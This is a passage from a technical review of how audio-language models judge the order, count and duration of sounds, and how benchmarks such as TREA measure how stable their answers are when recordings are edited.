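| Kimi-Audio | 58.0% | 60.3% | 59.4% |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 50.4% | 51.3% | 54.9% |

The study also reports scores close to 30% for Qwen2-Audio, but they match its results with silent recordings to two decimal places on all three tasks. Since Qwen2-Audio answered 61% of TREA's order questions correctly, the recordings may not have reached the model in this experiment, and it seems safer to disregard these scores.

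Audio Flamingo 3 did better with a short written description and no audio, scoring 71.6% when asked which sound started first. The descriptions may have helped without revealing the order. When a recording had too few sounds to fill the four options, the researchers added sounds from other categories, which a description of the recording makes easy to rule out.

Speech in the recording can also mislead a model about the order of sounds. In *One Waveform, Two Stories*, Wang, Li and Yoshino (2026) joined two environmental recordings with a gap of 0.2 seconds, then added a synthetic voice that stated an order. The statement was correct for one arrangement of the sounds and wrong for the reverse. Five open models, including Qwen3-Omni, made errors on order when the voice contradicted the sounds. The voice came after both sounds, so it can't have drowned them out. If a tester reorders sounds beneath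 a spoken commentary without changing the commentary to match, the test measures both whether the model follows the new order and whether the speech misleads it.

### Where models keep the order

Primus and Widmer looked inside three audio-language models (Audio Flamingo Next, MOSS-Audio and Qwen3-Omni) to find out how they link a sound with its position. Their method was to exchange parts of a model's internal activity between two mirrored recordings:

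1. Make a ten-second recording, $x$, with one event before another, and a mirrored version, $y$, with the order reversed.
2. Give the model each recording with the same question, such as whether the footsteps occur before or after the vacuum cleaner.
3. At one layer, replace the activity for chosen tokens in the run on $x$ with the activity from the run on $y$.
4. Let the model continue, and measure how far its answer moves towards the one for $y$.

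To get a number, they supplied the start of the answer ("the footsteps occur") and read off the probabilities of "before" and "after" as the next word. If $a^*$ is the correct word for $x$, the belief shift at layer $L$ is

$$S_L = \frac{p_x(a^*) - p_{\tilde{x}_L}(a^*)}{p_x(a^*) - p_y(a^*)},$$

where $\tilde{x}_L$ is the run with the replaced activity. Suppose the model gives "before" a probability of 0.9 for $x$ and 0.1 for $y$. If the replacement lowers the first figure to 0.3, the belief shift is $0.6/0.8 = 0.75$. A value of 0 means that the replacement had no effect, and 1 means that it had the same effect as reversing the recording.

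In the early layers, replacing the activity for the audio had a strong effect, while replacing the activity for the text had little. In the middle layers, replacing only the activity for the event names in the question changed the answer substantially. By the late layers, the names mattered less, and the final text token had the largest effect of any single token. Replacing the activity for the words "before or after" had almost no effect at any layer. The models therefore seem to attach a position to each event's name before comparing the two.

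Primus and Widmer trained a small network to use the activity for an event's name to estimate when the event occurred in a 30-second recording. The estimates were fairly rough, off by about 3.5 to 4 seconds on average, even for kinds of sound that weren't in the training examples. Always guessing the middle of the recording would give an average error of roughly 6 to 7 seconds if the events were evenly spread. With an error of 4 seconds, the estimates are often good enough to determine which of two well-separated sounds came first, but not to give a useful starting time.

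They also averaged the activity over many events at each position, after removing the part specific to each kind of sound. These averages follow a curved path from the start of the recording to the end. To find out whether the path represents elapsed seconds or the elapsed fraction of the recording, they used real household recordings of 15 to 30 seconds. They fitted the activity to each event's absolute time $t$ and to its relative position $t/T$, where $T$ is the length of the recording. The table shows how much of the variation each explains ($R^2$, where 1 is a perfect fit).

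| | Absolute time | Relative position |
|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo Next | 0.19 | 0.43 |
| MOSS-Audio | 0.31 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 0.30 | 0.52 |

Relative position fits better in all three models, though it leaves about half of the variation unexplained.

A good fit alone doesn't prove that a model uses this information, so Primus and Widmer changed it directly. They took the activity $h$ for an event's name and pushed it along the path towards the start or the end of the recording:

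$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha\rho\, d.$$

Here $d$ is the direction from the event's current position to the chosen end, $\rho$ is the size of the original activity and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. The recording stayed the same. Answers that opposed the push, such as "before" when the push was towards the end, changed 82% of the time in Audio Flamingo Next, 84.2% in MOSS-Audio and 70.7% in Qwen3-Omni. Answers that already agreed with the push stayed the same 99.5% of the time. These results are good evidence that the models use the stored positions when they answer questions about order.

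The same pushes didn't reliably move the starting times the models gave. In Audio Flamingo Next, pushing an event towards the start mostly changed the answer to 0 seconds, while pushing it towards the end had little effect. Without any push, that model already answered 0 seconds in 56.1% of cases. Primus and Widmer conclude that the models probably use a separate mechanism for exact times. Their experiments covered only three models, a few forms of question and fairly simple scenes with little overlap.

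Results on much longer recordings also suggest that order and exact timing are partly separate abilities. *MuLA-Bench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on recordings with a median length of nearly 37 minutes. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus scored similarly overall on questions about time (39.6% and 40.6%), but Gemini did better on order and Qwen on clock times, which had to be correct to within three seconds. The newer Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 66.7% on the two types of question together.

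A model that stores a position with each name may still store the wrong position. *A Closer Look at Failure Modes in Temporal Understanding* examined an earlier step, how models distribute their attention over a recording. Making Audio Flamingo 3's attention more concentrated, or DeSTA2.5-Audio's more even, corrected about 20% of their wrong answers. Increasing the total attention to audio corrected fewer. Changing every layer also made many correct answers wrong, but changing a single layer raised average accuracy from 55.9% to 59.1%. The researchers seem to have chosen that layer using results on the same questions, so the gain on new questions may be smaller.

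### Silence and relative position

If models store relative positions, adding silence could affect their answers about order even though the order stays the same. In the seven-second example, the dog's bark is centered at second 2 and the bell's ring at second 5, so their relative positions differ by $3/7$, or about 0.43. Adding seven seconds of silence at the end halves this difference to $3/14$, or about 0.21, and moves both events into the first half of the recording. Putting the same silence between the dog and the bell increases the difference to $10/14$, or about 0.71.

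This is an inference from the models' internal activity. Primus and Widmer did not test it, but it would be easy to check. If it is correct, adding silence at the end should cause more mistakes about whether the dog came before the bell than adding the same amount between the two sounds. If both edits caused the same number of mistakes, the extra length would be a more likely explanation than the change in relative position.

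## Changing how often and how long a sound occurs

Inserting silence, changing the volume and reordering events all leave every sound in the recording. The other edits in TREA and FESTA change the recording's contents by repeating a sound that is already there, deleting one occurrence of a repeated sound, adding a new kind of sound, or making a sound shorter or longer.

The table shows these edits applied to a five-second recording of two 1-second barks followed by a 3-second bell. Changed answers are in bold.

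| Edit | How many kinds of sound are there? | How many barks are there? | Which sound came last? | Which single event lasted longest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | Bell | Bell |
| Add a third bark after the second | 2 | **3** | Bell | Bell |
| Delete one bark | 2 | **1** | Bell | Bell |
| Delete both barks | **1** | **0** | Bell | Bell |
| Add a 1 s siren at the start | **3** | 2 | Bell | Bell |
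| Trim the bell to 0.5 s | 2 | 2 | Bell | **A bark** |
| Lengthen the second bark to 4 s | 2 | 2 | Bell | **A bark** |

If a recording contains two barks, adding a third changes the number of barks but not the number of kinds of sound. Adding a siren changes the number of kinds and leaves the number of barks at two. Bhattacharya and colleagues could therefore randomise repetitions in TREA, which asks for the number of unique sources, without changing the answer. In FESTA, they added new sounds to change it.

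Using TREA's edit with the question "how many barks are there?" would give misleading results. A model that counted perfectly would look unstable because its answer would change whenever the number of barks did, while a model that always answered "two" would look stable.

### Repeating, deleting and adding events

To add a third bark, an editor copies the 16,000 samples of the second bark and inserts them before the bell. If $b_1$, $b_2$ and $c$ are the samples of the two barks and the bell, the edit is

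$$(b_1, b_2, c) \rightarrow (b_1, b_2, b_2, c).$$

An exact copy of a dog's bark can sound mechanical, while a bark from a different recording may suggest a second dog. Another bark from the original recording, if there is one, avoids both problems. When the repeated sound is a word, as in stuttered speech, the transcript may or may not need to include the repetition.

Deleting a bark means cutting out its samples and then either closing the gap or filling it with silence. Closing the gap makes the bell start a second earlier. Filling it keeps the bell in place but adds a pause. The main risk to the label is deleting the last example of a sound, because that also reduces the number of kinds of sound. Software that randomises repetitions should therefore keep at least one example of each sound.

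Adding a sound changes the number of kinds of sound in a recording only if that kind isn't already there. A street recording, for example, may already contain a distant siren. The new sound also has to be loud enough to hear and different enough from the others. If an editor adds pouring water to a recording of rain, some listeners may still report one kind of sound.

Adding a sound to an everyday recording is easier than removing one. An editor can mix a siren into a street scene by adding its samples to the existing ones. Removing a siren that overlaps with traffic requires separating the two sounds, which usually leaves traces.

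### What makes a count ambiguous

Some sounds are continuous and can't be counted. *When Scaling Fails* (2026) describes a language model that writes counting questions from lists of sound events. The model is instructed to reject recordings that contain only continuous sound, such as wind or static, and to look for separate events such as barks, gunshots or footsteps. *Auto-AEG* (2026), which presents a way to build data for locating sounds in recordings, similarly separates continuous sounds from discrete ones.

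This division affects what an edit does. Joining a stretch of rain to a copy of itself makes one longer stretch of rain, so the edit changes duration rather than the number of occurrences. Looping a bark to make it last longer produces more barks, each as long as the original.

Discrete sounds can be ambiguous too, depending on the gaps between them. Suppose a listener treats two knocks as separate events only if the gap between them is longer than $\tau$ seconds. If the gaps between $n$ knocks are $g_1, \ldots, g_{n-1}$, the listener's count is

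$$N(\tau) = 1 + \#\{i : g_i > \tau\},$$

where $\#$ means "the number of". Take five knocks with gaps of 0.2, 0.2, 1.5 and 0.2 seconds. With $\tau = 0.1$ the count is five, and with $\tau = 0.5$ it is two. Both answers are reasonable, since the recording has five knocks in two bursts. If all the gaps were 0.2 seconds, the only possible counts would be five and one, so irregular gaps add plausible answers. Very fast sounds, such as a woodpecker's drumming, are easy to hear as one event. Asking for "individual knocks" or "bursts of knocking" removes much of the doubt.

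Overlap is harder to fix with wording. If two dogs bark at the same moment, a timeline lists two barks, but a listener may hear only one. In *UNICBench*, Rong, Han and colleagues (2026) name overlapping sounds, short events and differences in how finely people mark events as the main difficulties in audio counting. Two people independently annotated each item in their counting benchmark, and a further step settled disagreements. This makes the labels consistent, though other listeners may still group the sounds differently.

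Chen and colleagues compared a clean counting task with a cluttered one in *AudioICL-Bench*. The clean recordings had one to eight non-overlapping percussive hits on a silent background. The cluttered ones had animal sounds laid over the hits. After five worked examples, Qwen3-Omni gave the exact number for 68.3% of the clean recordings and 29.7% of the cluttered ones. Gemini 3 Flash scored 36.0% and 26.0%, and guessing would give 12.5% on either task. But DeSTA2.5-Audio did slightly better with clutter, scoring 28.3% against 20.7% on the clean recordings.

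The instructions didn't mention counting, so the models had to infer the task from the examples. Some errors may come from inferring the wrong rule, such as counting the animal sounds as well. Without any instructions, Qwen3-Omni's score on the clean recordings fell to 5.0%, so its 68.3% doesn't measure counting alone either.

### Trimming and extending

Trimming a sound usually means cutting samples from its end and adding a short fade. Cutting from the start is riskier because many sounds are easiest to recognise from their first moments. For example, a bell without its strike may sound like a hum.

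In a recording made of clips joined end to end, trimming can't change the order. If event $i$ lasts $d_i$ seconds, event $k$ starts at

$$t_k = \sum_{i<k} d_i.$$

When sounds play one after another, changing their durations doesn't change their order, as long as every duration is greater than zero. Bhattacharya and colleagues could therefore vary the durations freely for TREA's order questions, provided that each sound stayed recognisable. When sounds overlap, changing their durations can change their order. If a dog starts barking just before a bell rings, cutting the start of the bark can make the bell come first, and cutting the end of either sound can change which one finishes last.

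For duration questions, the margin between the longest event and the next longest determines whether trimming is safe. The bell lasts 3 seconds and each bark 1 second, so the bell remains the longest event if the editor cuts less than 2 seconds from it. A cut of 1.8 seconds keeps the label correct but leaves a 1.2-second bell, which many people couldn't reliably judge to be longer than a 1-second bark. Random trimming could remove the clear margin in TREA's duration questions.

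There are three main ways to extend a sound. The safest is to use a longer part of the source recording, but ESC-50's clips are only five seconds long. Looping works for steady sounds such as rain. Stretching a bark doesn't add more barks, but at four times its original length it may no longer sound like a dog.

### How well models count

In *XModBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave models audio and four written options. The order questions used three to five clips of different activities joined together, and the counting questions used clearly repeated sounds, such as knocks or claps. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 96.18% of the order questions correctly but only 57.36% of the counting questions. People scored 90.0% across the benchmark's three tasks about time.

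The third task asked for a simple calculation based on the count, such as doubling it. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 75.78%, which is odd because the calculation requires the count. Doubling may have spread the options further apart, so that a rough count was enough to choose correctly. Counting was harder than order for some models but not all. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored higher on counting (49.6%) than on order (41.4%), and Qwen2.5-Omni scored close to the guessing rate of 25% on both.

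UNICBench requires the model to give a number instead of choosing an option. Its audio part has 2,905 questions, 1,860 of them about short recordings of everyday sounds such as alarms and dog barks. The rest are about meetings, where the model may have to count the questions people asked or other features of the conversation. The share of exact answers ranged from 2.0% for Phi-4-Multimodal to 48.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

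These percentages leave out replies without a usable number. The Gemini and GPT models gave a usable number for only about 64% of the questions, and the correct answer to each of those questions was ten or less. The recordings of everyday sounds also make up 64% of the questions, so these models probably gave no usable answers about the meetings.

Even 48.0% is weak evidence of counting. The correct answers for the everyday sounds average 1.56, so if none of them is zero, at least 44% are one. A program that always answered "one" would then be exactly right at least 44% of the time, with an average error of 0.56. The smallest average error for any of the 13 models was 0.6.

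Larger numbers were much harder. Qwen3-Omni answered every question, including those about meetings, and was off by 29.6 on average. Always answering "zero" would be off by 30.3 on average, since that is the average correct answer in the whole audio part.

Qwen3-Omni's counting scores vary widely between tests. The table includes two results from Sun and colleagues' *SonicBench* and one from Shi and colleagues. People answered every counting question in *SonicBench* correctly.

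| Counting test | Qwen3-Omni | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Judge one clip, two options (Sun and colleagues) | 99% | 50% |
| Compare two clips, two options (Sun and colleagues) | 65% | 50% |
| Give the exact number of hits, one to eight (Chen and colleagues) | 68.3% | 12.5% |
| The same with animal sounds added (Chen and colleagues) | 29.7% | 12.5% |
| Multiple choice (Shi and colleagues) | 43.9% | Not reported |
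| Give any number, including large ones (Rong and colleagues) | 21.8% | No fixed rate |

Both the recordings and the questions differ, so the table doesn't isolate one cause. But a tester who relied only on the first row would conclude that the model can count, which is true only for simple questions. The 65% figure is especially relevant to edited recordings, because comparing two clips is similar to noticing that one copy has an extra bark.

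Counting also seems to depend more than loudness does on processing after the audio encoder. Sun and colleagues' small classifiers, which received only the encoders' output, often scored below 60% when judging the count in a single clip. The count may not exist in any simple form until the language model has combined information from the whole recording. *SpectCount* (2026) describes training audio-language models on synthetic counting signals. Retraining only the language model gave higher accuracy than retraining only the encoder (77.0% against 75.2%), which fits this explanation, though the difference is small.

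### Judging duration with and without help

Qwen3-Omni answered 77% of SonicBench's duration questions correctly, compared with 92% for people. People were better at comparing two clips (100%) than at judging one (83%), while the model was slightly worse at comparing two (73%) than at judging one (80%). Written reasoning doesn't necessarily help. In one example, MiMo-Audio was asked whether a clip was longer than 2.4 seconds and answered incorrectly both with and without reasoning, and the reasoning included a false estimate of about 2.5 seconds.

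Better measurements of when sounds occur improve the model's answers. Shi and colleagues' grounding tool, the separate network that marks when a named sound starts and stops, raised Qwen3-Omni's accuracy on all 609 questions about time from 57.80% to 71.26%, a gain of 82 correct answers.

| Type of question | Number of questions | Without the tool | With the tool | Extra correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
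| Start and end times | 144 | 53.47% | 82.64% | 42 |
| Duration | 106 | 50.94% | 83.02% | 34 |
| Order | 151 | 71.52% | 74.17% | 4 |
| Counting | 114 | 43.86% | 45.61% | 2 |
| Other | 94 | 67.02% | 67.02% | 0 |

The tool gives the model each sound's duration, which answers many duration questions almost directly. For counting, the model needs one interval per event, which the tool doesn't reliably provide. Shi and colleagues trained the tool to decide whether a sound is present at each moment, with no penalty for getting the number of events wrong. They note that merged or split intervals can lead to wrong counts.

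The tool's settings can cause it to merge separate sounds. It gives each sound 50 scores a second and smooths them by replacing each score with the median of 15 neighbouring ones. It then joins consecutive moments in which the sound seems present into one interval. If two longer barks are no more than 0.14 seconds (seven scores) apart, the smoothing fills the gap and the tool reports them as one. An isolated knock that lasts 0.14 seconds or less disappears. Each of these errors changes the count of a sound but barely affects its total duration.

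### Counting edits and models that cannot count

If a model can't count, we can learn little from its response to a counting edit about how it handles the edit. The table compares three hypothetical models on four-option questions. The second and third models ignore the recording.

| Model | Answers that change when the correct answer stays the same | Answers that change when the correct answer changes |
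|---|---|---|
| Counts perfectly | 0% | 100% |
| Always picks the same option | 0% | 0% |
| Picks an option at random each time | 75% | 75% |

TREA's repetition edit measures only the first column, where a perfect counter and a model with a fixed answer get the same result. Some models do give nearly fixed answers. Sun and colleagues found that MiMo-Audio, without written reasoning, chose option A for more than 90% of SonicBench's counting questions, even when they reversed the options, and scored 50%. Adding or removing barks would rarely change its choice. SALMONN's counts on TREA are also stable, but most are wrong.

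Checking accuracy on the unedited recordings first helps to rule out such models, but that accuracy should be compared with simple strategies, such as always giving the most common answer, as well as with random guessing. *BEANS-Next and ROOTS* (2026), which covers tests on animal sounds, includes another check, a counting test with noise in place of the recording and with no audio at all. If a model gives much the same counts in every case, it isn't basing them on the animal sounds.

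A series of edits is more informative than a single one. A tester could make copies of a recording with one to six barks and ask the model how many barks are in each. If the answers are 1, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 4, the model's count tends to rise with the number of barks but is too low above three. A single edit from two barks to three would not reveal the undercounting, because the model answers both correctly.

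## Scoring how often answers change

To score a model on a whole set of recordings, Bhattacharya and colleagues first calculate its flip rate for each one, which they call its uncertainty. Let $x_n$ be an original recording with its question, $x_n^1, \ldots, x_n^N$ its altered copies, and $M(x)$ the option that the model chooses for $x$. The uncertainty is

$$U_n = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[M(x_n^i) \neq M(x_n)\right],$$

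where each term in the sum is 1 if the two answers differ and 0 if they match. Each original had 60 altered copies, so a model that changed its answer on 15 of them would have an uncertainty of 15/60, or 0.25.

The expected uncertainty is the average over $K$ originals:

$$\mathrm{EUE} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{n=1}^{K} U_n.$$

If the model changed 15 answers for one recording, none for a second and 45 for a third, the three uncertainties would be 0.25, 0 and 0.75, and the expected uncertainty would be 0.33.

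A lot depends on the model's answer to the original. Suppose it answers "siren" for the original and "dog" for all 60 copies. Its uncertainty is 1, the maximum, although it gave the same answer 60 times out of 61. Wei, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Ear of the Listener*, use a measure that treats all versions of a question equally. If $p(o)$ is the share of versions on which the model chooses option $o$, the entropy is

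$$H = -\sum_{o} p(o)\log_4 p(o).$$

The score is 0 when the model always chooses the same option and 1 when it spreads its answers evenly over four options. In the siren example, the score is only about 0.06.

### The experiment on TREA

To save computing time, Bhattacharya and colleagues used only 15 of the 200 originals for each task. They made 15 edited versions of each recording and 4 rewordings of each question, and gave the models every combination. This produced 60 altered inputs per original, 900 per task and 2,700 in all.

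The table shows the share of altered inputs each model answered correctly and, under "changed", the expected uncertainty as a percentage. In the last row, LLaMA-3.3-70B answers from SALMONN's description of the recording.

| | Duration: correct | Duration: changed | Order: correct | Order: changed | Count: correct | Count: changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 48.7% | 31.1% | 49.3% | 23.0% | 16.6% | 24.4% |
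| SALMONN | 46.2% | 24.3% | 41.0% | 33.2% | 17.3% | 7.0% |
| SALMONN + LLaMA | 52.4% | 41.9% | 63.8% | 26.7% | 51.7% | 53.2% |

On counting, SALMONN changed only 7.0% of its answers but got only 17.3% right. It kept its original answer on 93.0% of the altered inputs, so even if all its correct answers were among those, it repeated a wrong answer on at least 75.7% of the inputs. Adding the text model raised accuracy to 51.7% and the share of changed answers to 53.2%. The pair kept its answer on only 46.8% of the inputs, so it must have switched from a wrong answer to the right one on at least 4.9%.

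A model with no fixed preference for one option may still be consistently wrong if it uses the recording but makes the same mistake every time, for example by always taking rain and running water for one source. Conversely, a model may choose the right answer by such a narrow margin that a small change in volume switches it to another option. The pair's answers on counting may be unstable simply because SALMONN's description sometimes leaves out a sound, which LLaMA then cannot count.

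Bhattacharya and colleagues conclude that accuracy and uncertainty don't necessarily go together. Across the nine pairs of figures in the table, higher accuracy came with more changed answers (a correlation of about 0.56), but nine pairs are too few to rule out chance.

### What 15 recordings can show

Copies of the same recording have a lot in common, so 900 altered inputs made from 15 originals provide much less information than 900 separate recordings would. SALMONN's 7.0% on counting is 63 changed answers. Each original has 60 altered copies, so a single recording could account for 60 of those changes if SALMONN's answer to the original was a fluke.

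A 95% interval should therefore treat the recording as the unit. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the uncertainties across recordings, the interval is roughly

$$\mathrm{EUE} \pm t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{K}},$$

where $t$ is about 2.14 for 15 recordings. Bhattacharya and colleagues don't report $s$. If it were 0.25, the margin would be about 14 percentage points, so an expected uncertainty of 25% would be compatible with anything from 11% to 39%. Treating the 900 inputs as independent would give a margin of about 3 points, which is far too optimistic. With 100 recordings and the same $s$, the margin would be about 5 points.

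By this standard, the difference between Qwen2-Audio and SALMONN on order (23.0% against 33.2%) could easily be due to chance, but the jump from 7.0% to 53.2% on counting is probably too big to be explained that way.

The 15 originals may not be typical of the full set, either. Qwen2-Audio answered 38.5% of all 200 original duration questions correctly, but 48.7% of the altered ones. The edits are unlikely to have made the questions easier, so the 15 chosen were probably easier to begin with.

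A second problem is that the score mixes the effects of sound and wording. A model that ignores the recording but changes its answer whenever it gets one particular wording would change 15 of 60 answers, for an uncertainty of 0.25. A model that ignores the wording but changes its answer for 4 of the 15 edited recordings would change 16, for an uncertainty of 0.27. The scores are nearly the same, though the audio edits affect only the second model's answers. Breaking the results down by wording and by edited recording would separate the two effects, but Bhattacharya and colleagues report only totals across all wordings and edits.

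The wording of an instruction can greatly affect a model's error rate. Tay, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Basics*, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro ten wordings of the same transcription instruction. The standard deviation of the error rates across the ten wordings was 46.1 percentage points for Chinese children's speech and at most 0.6 points for English speech.

### Testing one edit at a time

A better design would change only one thing at a time:

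1. Keep the wording of the question and the order of the options fixed.
2. Run each original several times without editing it, and count how often the answer changes anyway.
3. Apply a single edit to every original at several strengths.
4. Subtract the rate for unedited runs from the rate at each strength.
5. Calculate the interval over originals, for instance by redrawing the set of originals at random thousands of times, each with all its copies, and noting how much the result varies.

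If $F(s)$ is the flip rate at edit strength $s$ and $F_0$ is the flip rate between unedited runs, the effect of the edit is $F(s) - F_0$. For example, if 10% of answers change after two seconds of added silence and 4% change between unedited runs, the silence accounts for about 6 percentage points.

This needn't take more runs than the original experiment. Each of TREA's 200 order questions could be run four times unedited, four times with different lengths of silence and four times with different changes in volume. That makes 2,400 runs, fewer than the 2,700 altered inputs that Bhattacharya and colleagues used, although it covers only one task and two edits.

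The unedited runs matter because some models often change their answers for no obvious reason. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), shuffling the answer options on a law school admission exam changed the result on 0.5% to 6.2% of questions for leading text models and on 25% to 30% for small ones. The small models gained about as many correct answers as they lost, which the researchers attribute to randomness. But shuffling could also help on some questions and hurt on about as many others. Repeating the questions unshuffled would distinguish these explanations.

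Unedited runs are especially important when the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word, is high. When Li and colleagues raised the temperature in their experiments with irrelevant audio, many more answers changed between right and wrong.

Setting the temperature to zero removes most of this variation. The cut-and-rejoin control described earlier can then show how many answers change after an edit that should be inaudible.

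Testing an edit at several strengths helps to show whether it is causing the answers to change. Li and colleagues added noise at -60, -40 and -20 dBFS, and more answers changed as the noise got louder. A steady rise like this is hard to explain by chance. Testing several strengths can also show the strength at which problems start. When Tay and colleagues added increasing echo to speech, Qwen2-Audio's average error rate rose gradually, but the error rate at the cutoff for its worst tenth of recordings rose faster. An average flip rate can hide the same pattern, so it makes sense to report the spread of uncertainties across recordings as well.

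### Influence rate and calibration error

Li and colleagues' influence rate counts only answers that change between right and wrong. Suppose that, of 100 answers, 10 change from right to wrong, 5 from wrong to right and 12 from one wrong option to another. The flip rate is 27% and the influence rate is 15%, while accuracy falls by 5 percentage points.

The flip rate and the influence rate are equal on yes-or-no questions, which have only one wrong answer, but they can differ widely on four-option questions. A model that guesses at random each time has a flip rate of 75% but an influence rate of 37.5%. The gap matters most for weak models, because most of their answers are wrong both before and after the edit.

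Calibration error measures whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Bhattacharya and colleagues took the probability that the model gave its chosen answer as its confidence and sorted the answers into groups of similar confidence. If group $b$ contains a share $w_b$ of the answers, the expected calibration error is

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b w_b\,\left|\mathrm{acc}(b) - \mathrm{conf}(b)\right|,$$

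where $\mathrm{acc}(b)$ is the group's accuracy and $\mathrm{conf}(b)$ its average confidence. Suppose a model gives half its answers with 90% confidence and gets 60% of them right, and gives the other half with 50% confidence and gets 50% right. Its calibration error is $0.5 \times 0.3 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.15$.

Unlike the flip rate, calibration error requires the correct answers and access to the model's probabilities, and the two measures can rank results in opposite orders. On order questions, SALMONN had a calibration error of 12.7%, the lowest in the experiment, but changed a third of its answers. On counting questions, it changed only 7.0% of its answers but had a calibration error of 42.2%. Qwen2-Audio's calibration error on counting was 60.3%. Its answers there were right 16.6% of the time, so if it was overconfident in every group, its average confidence was about 77%.

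### Scoring transcripts against a reference

The flip rate doesn't suit speech recognition well, because a transcript that differs by one word in twenty would count as fully changed. Developers of speech recognisers usually compare the transcript with a reference, a written record of what the speaker said. Shah and colleagues do this in Speech Robust Bench, whose scenarios include background noise, echo, changes in speed and pitch, accents, dinner parties and deliberate attacks. Their basic measure is degradation, the rise in word error rate over clean speech. If a recogniser gets 6% of words wrong on clean speech and 16% with echo, the degradation is 10 percentage points.

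A plain average over scenarios would give the most weight to the hardest ones. Shah and colleagues therefore divide each degradation by an estimate of how much the scenario harms sound quality. They get this estimate from two programs that predict how people would rate a recording. Errors on lightly damaged speech then count for more. Some of the adjusted scores are hard to interpret. For accented Spanish, the division raised the degradation of the recogniser Canary from 205 points to about 700, because an accent hardly lowers the estimated sound quality.

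| English results | Word error rate, clean speech | Average adjusted degradation |
|---|---|---|
| Parakeet (RNN-T, 1.1 billion parameters) | 5.9% | 15.0 |
| Canary | 6.0% | 17.5 |
| Whisper large-v2 | 8.0% | 13.0 |
| Wav2Vec 2.0 large | 9.7% | 42.4 |

Whisper made more errors than Canary on clean speech but was more robust in difficult conditions. Canary topped a public leaderboard where Whisper ranked tenth, so a developer who relied on that leaderboard could have picked the less robust model.

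Like a change in accuracy, this measure misses some changes. If a speaker says "eighty" and a recogniser writes "eighteen" before an edit and "eight" after it, the degradation is zero. The word error rate between the two transcripts would show the change and, like the flip rate, would not need a reference.

Tay and colleagues' more recent benchmark, WildASR, tests seven recognisers on real speech in four languages. Its section on recording conditions applies one edit at a time, most of them at several strengths. The table shows average word error rates for English.

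| Edit | Read speech | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.1% | 19.9% |
| Echo | 9.5% | 31.9% |
| Distant microphone | 15.8% | 26.0% |
| Landline telephone | 10.4% | 20.5% |
| Mobile telephone | 5.2% | 22.9% |
| Clipping | 15.6% | 30.6% |
| Short bursts of noise between stretches of speech | 6.7% | 87.6% |

The noise bursts add at most two seconds to a recording and leave all the words in place. They raised the error rate by about 2.5 points for read speech and by 67.7 points for conversation. For Japanese conversation, the character error rate reached 138.7%, so the recognisers must have inserted at least 39 characters for every 100 in the reference. People who transcribed samples from the benchmark had an average error rate of 4.7%, so the speech was clear enough to transcribe.

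Gemini 3 Pro had an error rate of 3.8% on clean read speech and 61.2% on conversation with noise bursts. The two figures come from different recordings, so the difference isn't due to the noise alone. In *Mind the Accent Gap* (2026), a study of recognisers for financial voice assistants, the error rate rose from 6.0% on clean speech to 28.6% in a condition that combines several problems, so the increase doesn't show how much each one contributed.

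Ranking models by degradation instead of error rate can reverse their order. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026), researchers masked 30% of each recording in chunks. Wav2Vec2-large's error rate rose by 26.8 points, from 32.1% to 58.9%. Qwen3-1.7B, which the researchers call the most robust model, reached only 33.9%, but its error rate on clean speech was 4.7%, so its rise of 29.2 points was slightly larger. The error rate on masked speech is more useful for choosing a recogniser, though the rise is a better measure of the effect of masking.

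### The order of the answer options

In multiple-choice tests, the order of the options can also change a model's answers. Wei and colleagues turned 400 general-knowledge questions and their options into synthetic speech. They used seven accents across English, Chinese and Korean, a male and a female voice, and two orders of options, which gave 28 versions of each question, or 11,200 in all.

Reversing the order of the options lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy for all 14 combinations of accent and voice, by 0.5 to 6.75 points (2.6 on average). Switching between the male and female voice changed accuracy by up to 4 points, with the female voice doing better in six comparisons, the male voice in seven, and one tie. Wei and colleagues also changed the speed and volume of the English questions, and speed had the larger effect.

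They report that agreement between the two orders was worse than chance for nearly every model, but this is probably because they compared the letters chosen rather than the content. When the options are reversed, the content under A moves to D, so a model that picks the same content both times gives two different letters. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 71.1% accuracy in one order and 68.5% in the other, so it must have chosen the correct content in both orders at least 39.6% of the time, well above the 25% agreement expected from guessing. The accuracy figures are more reliable than the reported agreement.

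In *AudioJev*, Lv, Li and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by matching each letter to the content of its option before comparing answers. They trained an audio-language model to give each option the same probability wherever it appears in the list. Reordering the options at random still changed 13.09% of its answers on MMAU and 15.44% on MMAR, two general tests of audio understanding. Without this training, the figures were 14.10% and 18.20%. The model's answers come directly from the option probabilities, with no random choice of words, so such a choice can't explain many of these changes.

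Some models also favour particular letters. In *Hearing the Order*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) moved the correct answer to A, B, C and D in turn for six audio-language models. Accuracy varied by about 5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and the two Qwen2.5-Omni models, and by up to nearly 24% for Phi-4-Multimodal, which often favoured A and avoided D. The correct answer was A for 38.3% of the MMAU questions they used and D for 12.6%, so a preference for A raises a model's score. Moving the correct answers changed the models' ranking.

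A high flip rate under reordering doesn't prove that a model favours a letter, though. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) measured flip rate and position preference separately in 41 versions of text models. The flip rate mostly followed accuracy and uncertainty, while position preference followed bias towards particular option symbols.

Keeping the answer options in the same order across audio edits prevents reordering from adding to the flip rate, but it doesn't remove a model's preference for one letter. Lin and colleagues ran each question with its options in several orders and took the most common answer. For Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on MMAU, this raised accuracy from 73.96% to 75.99% with four orders and to 78.03% with all 24.

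## Testing whether answers change when they should

A model that answers from the question alone passes every test in which the correct answer stays the same. No edit to the sound can change its answer, so its flip rate is zero, the same as a perfect model's. To tell the two apart, a tester has to remove the recording or edit it so that the correct answer changes.

### Replacing the whole recording

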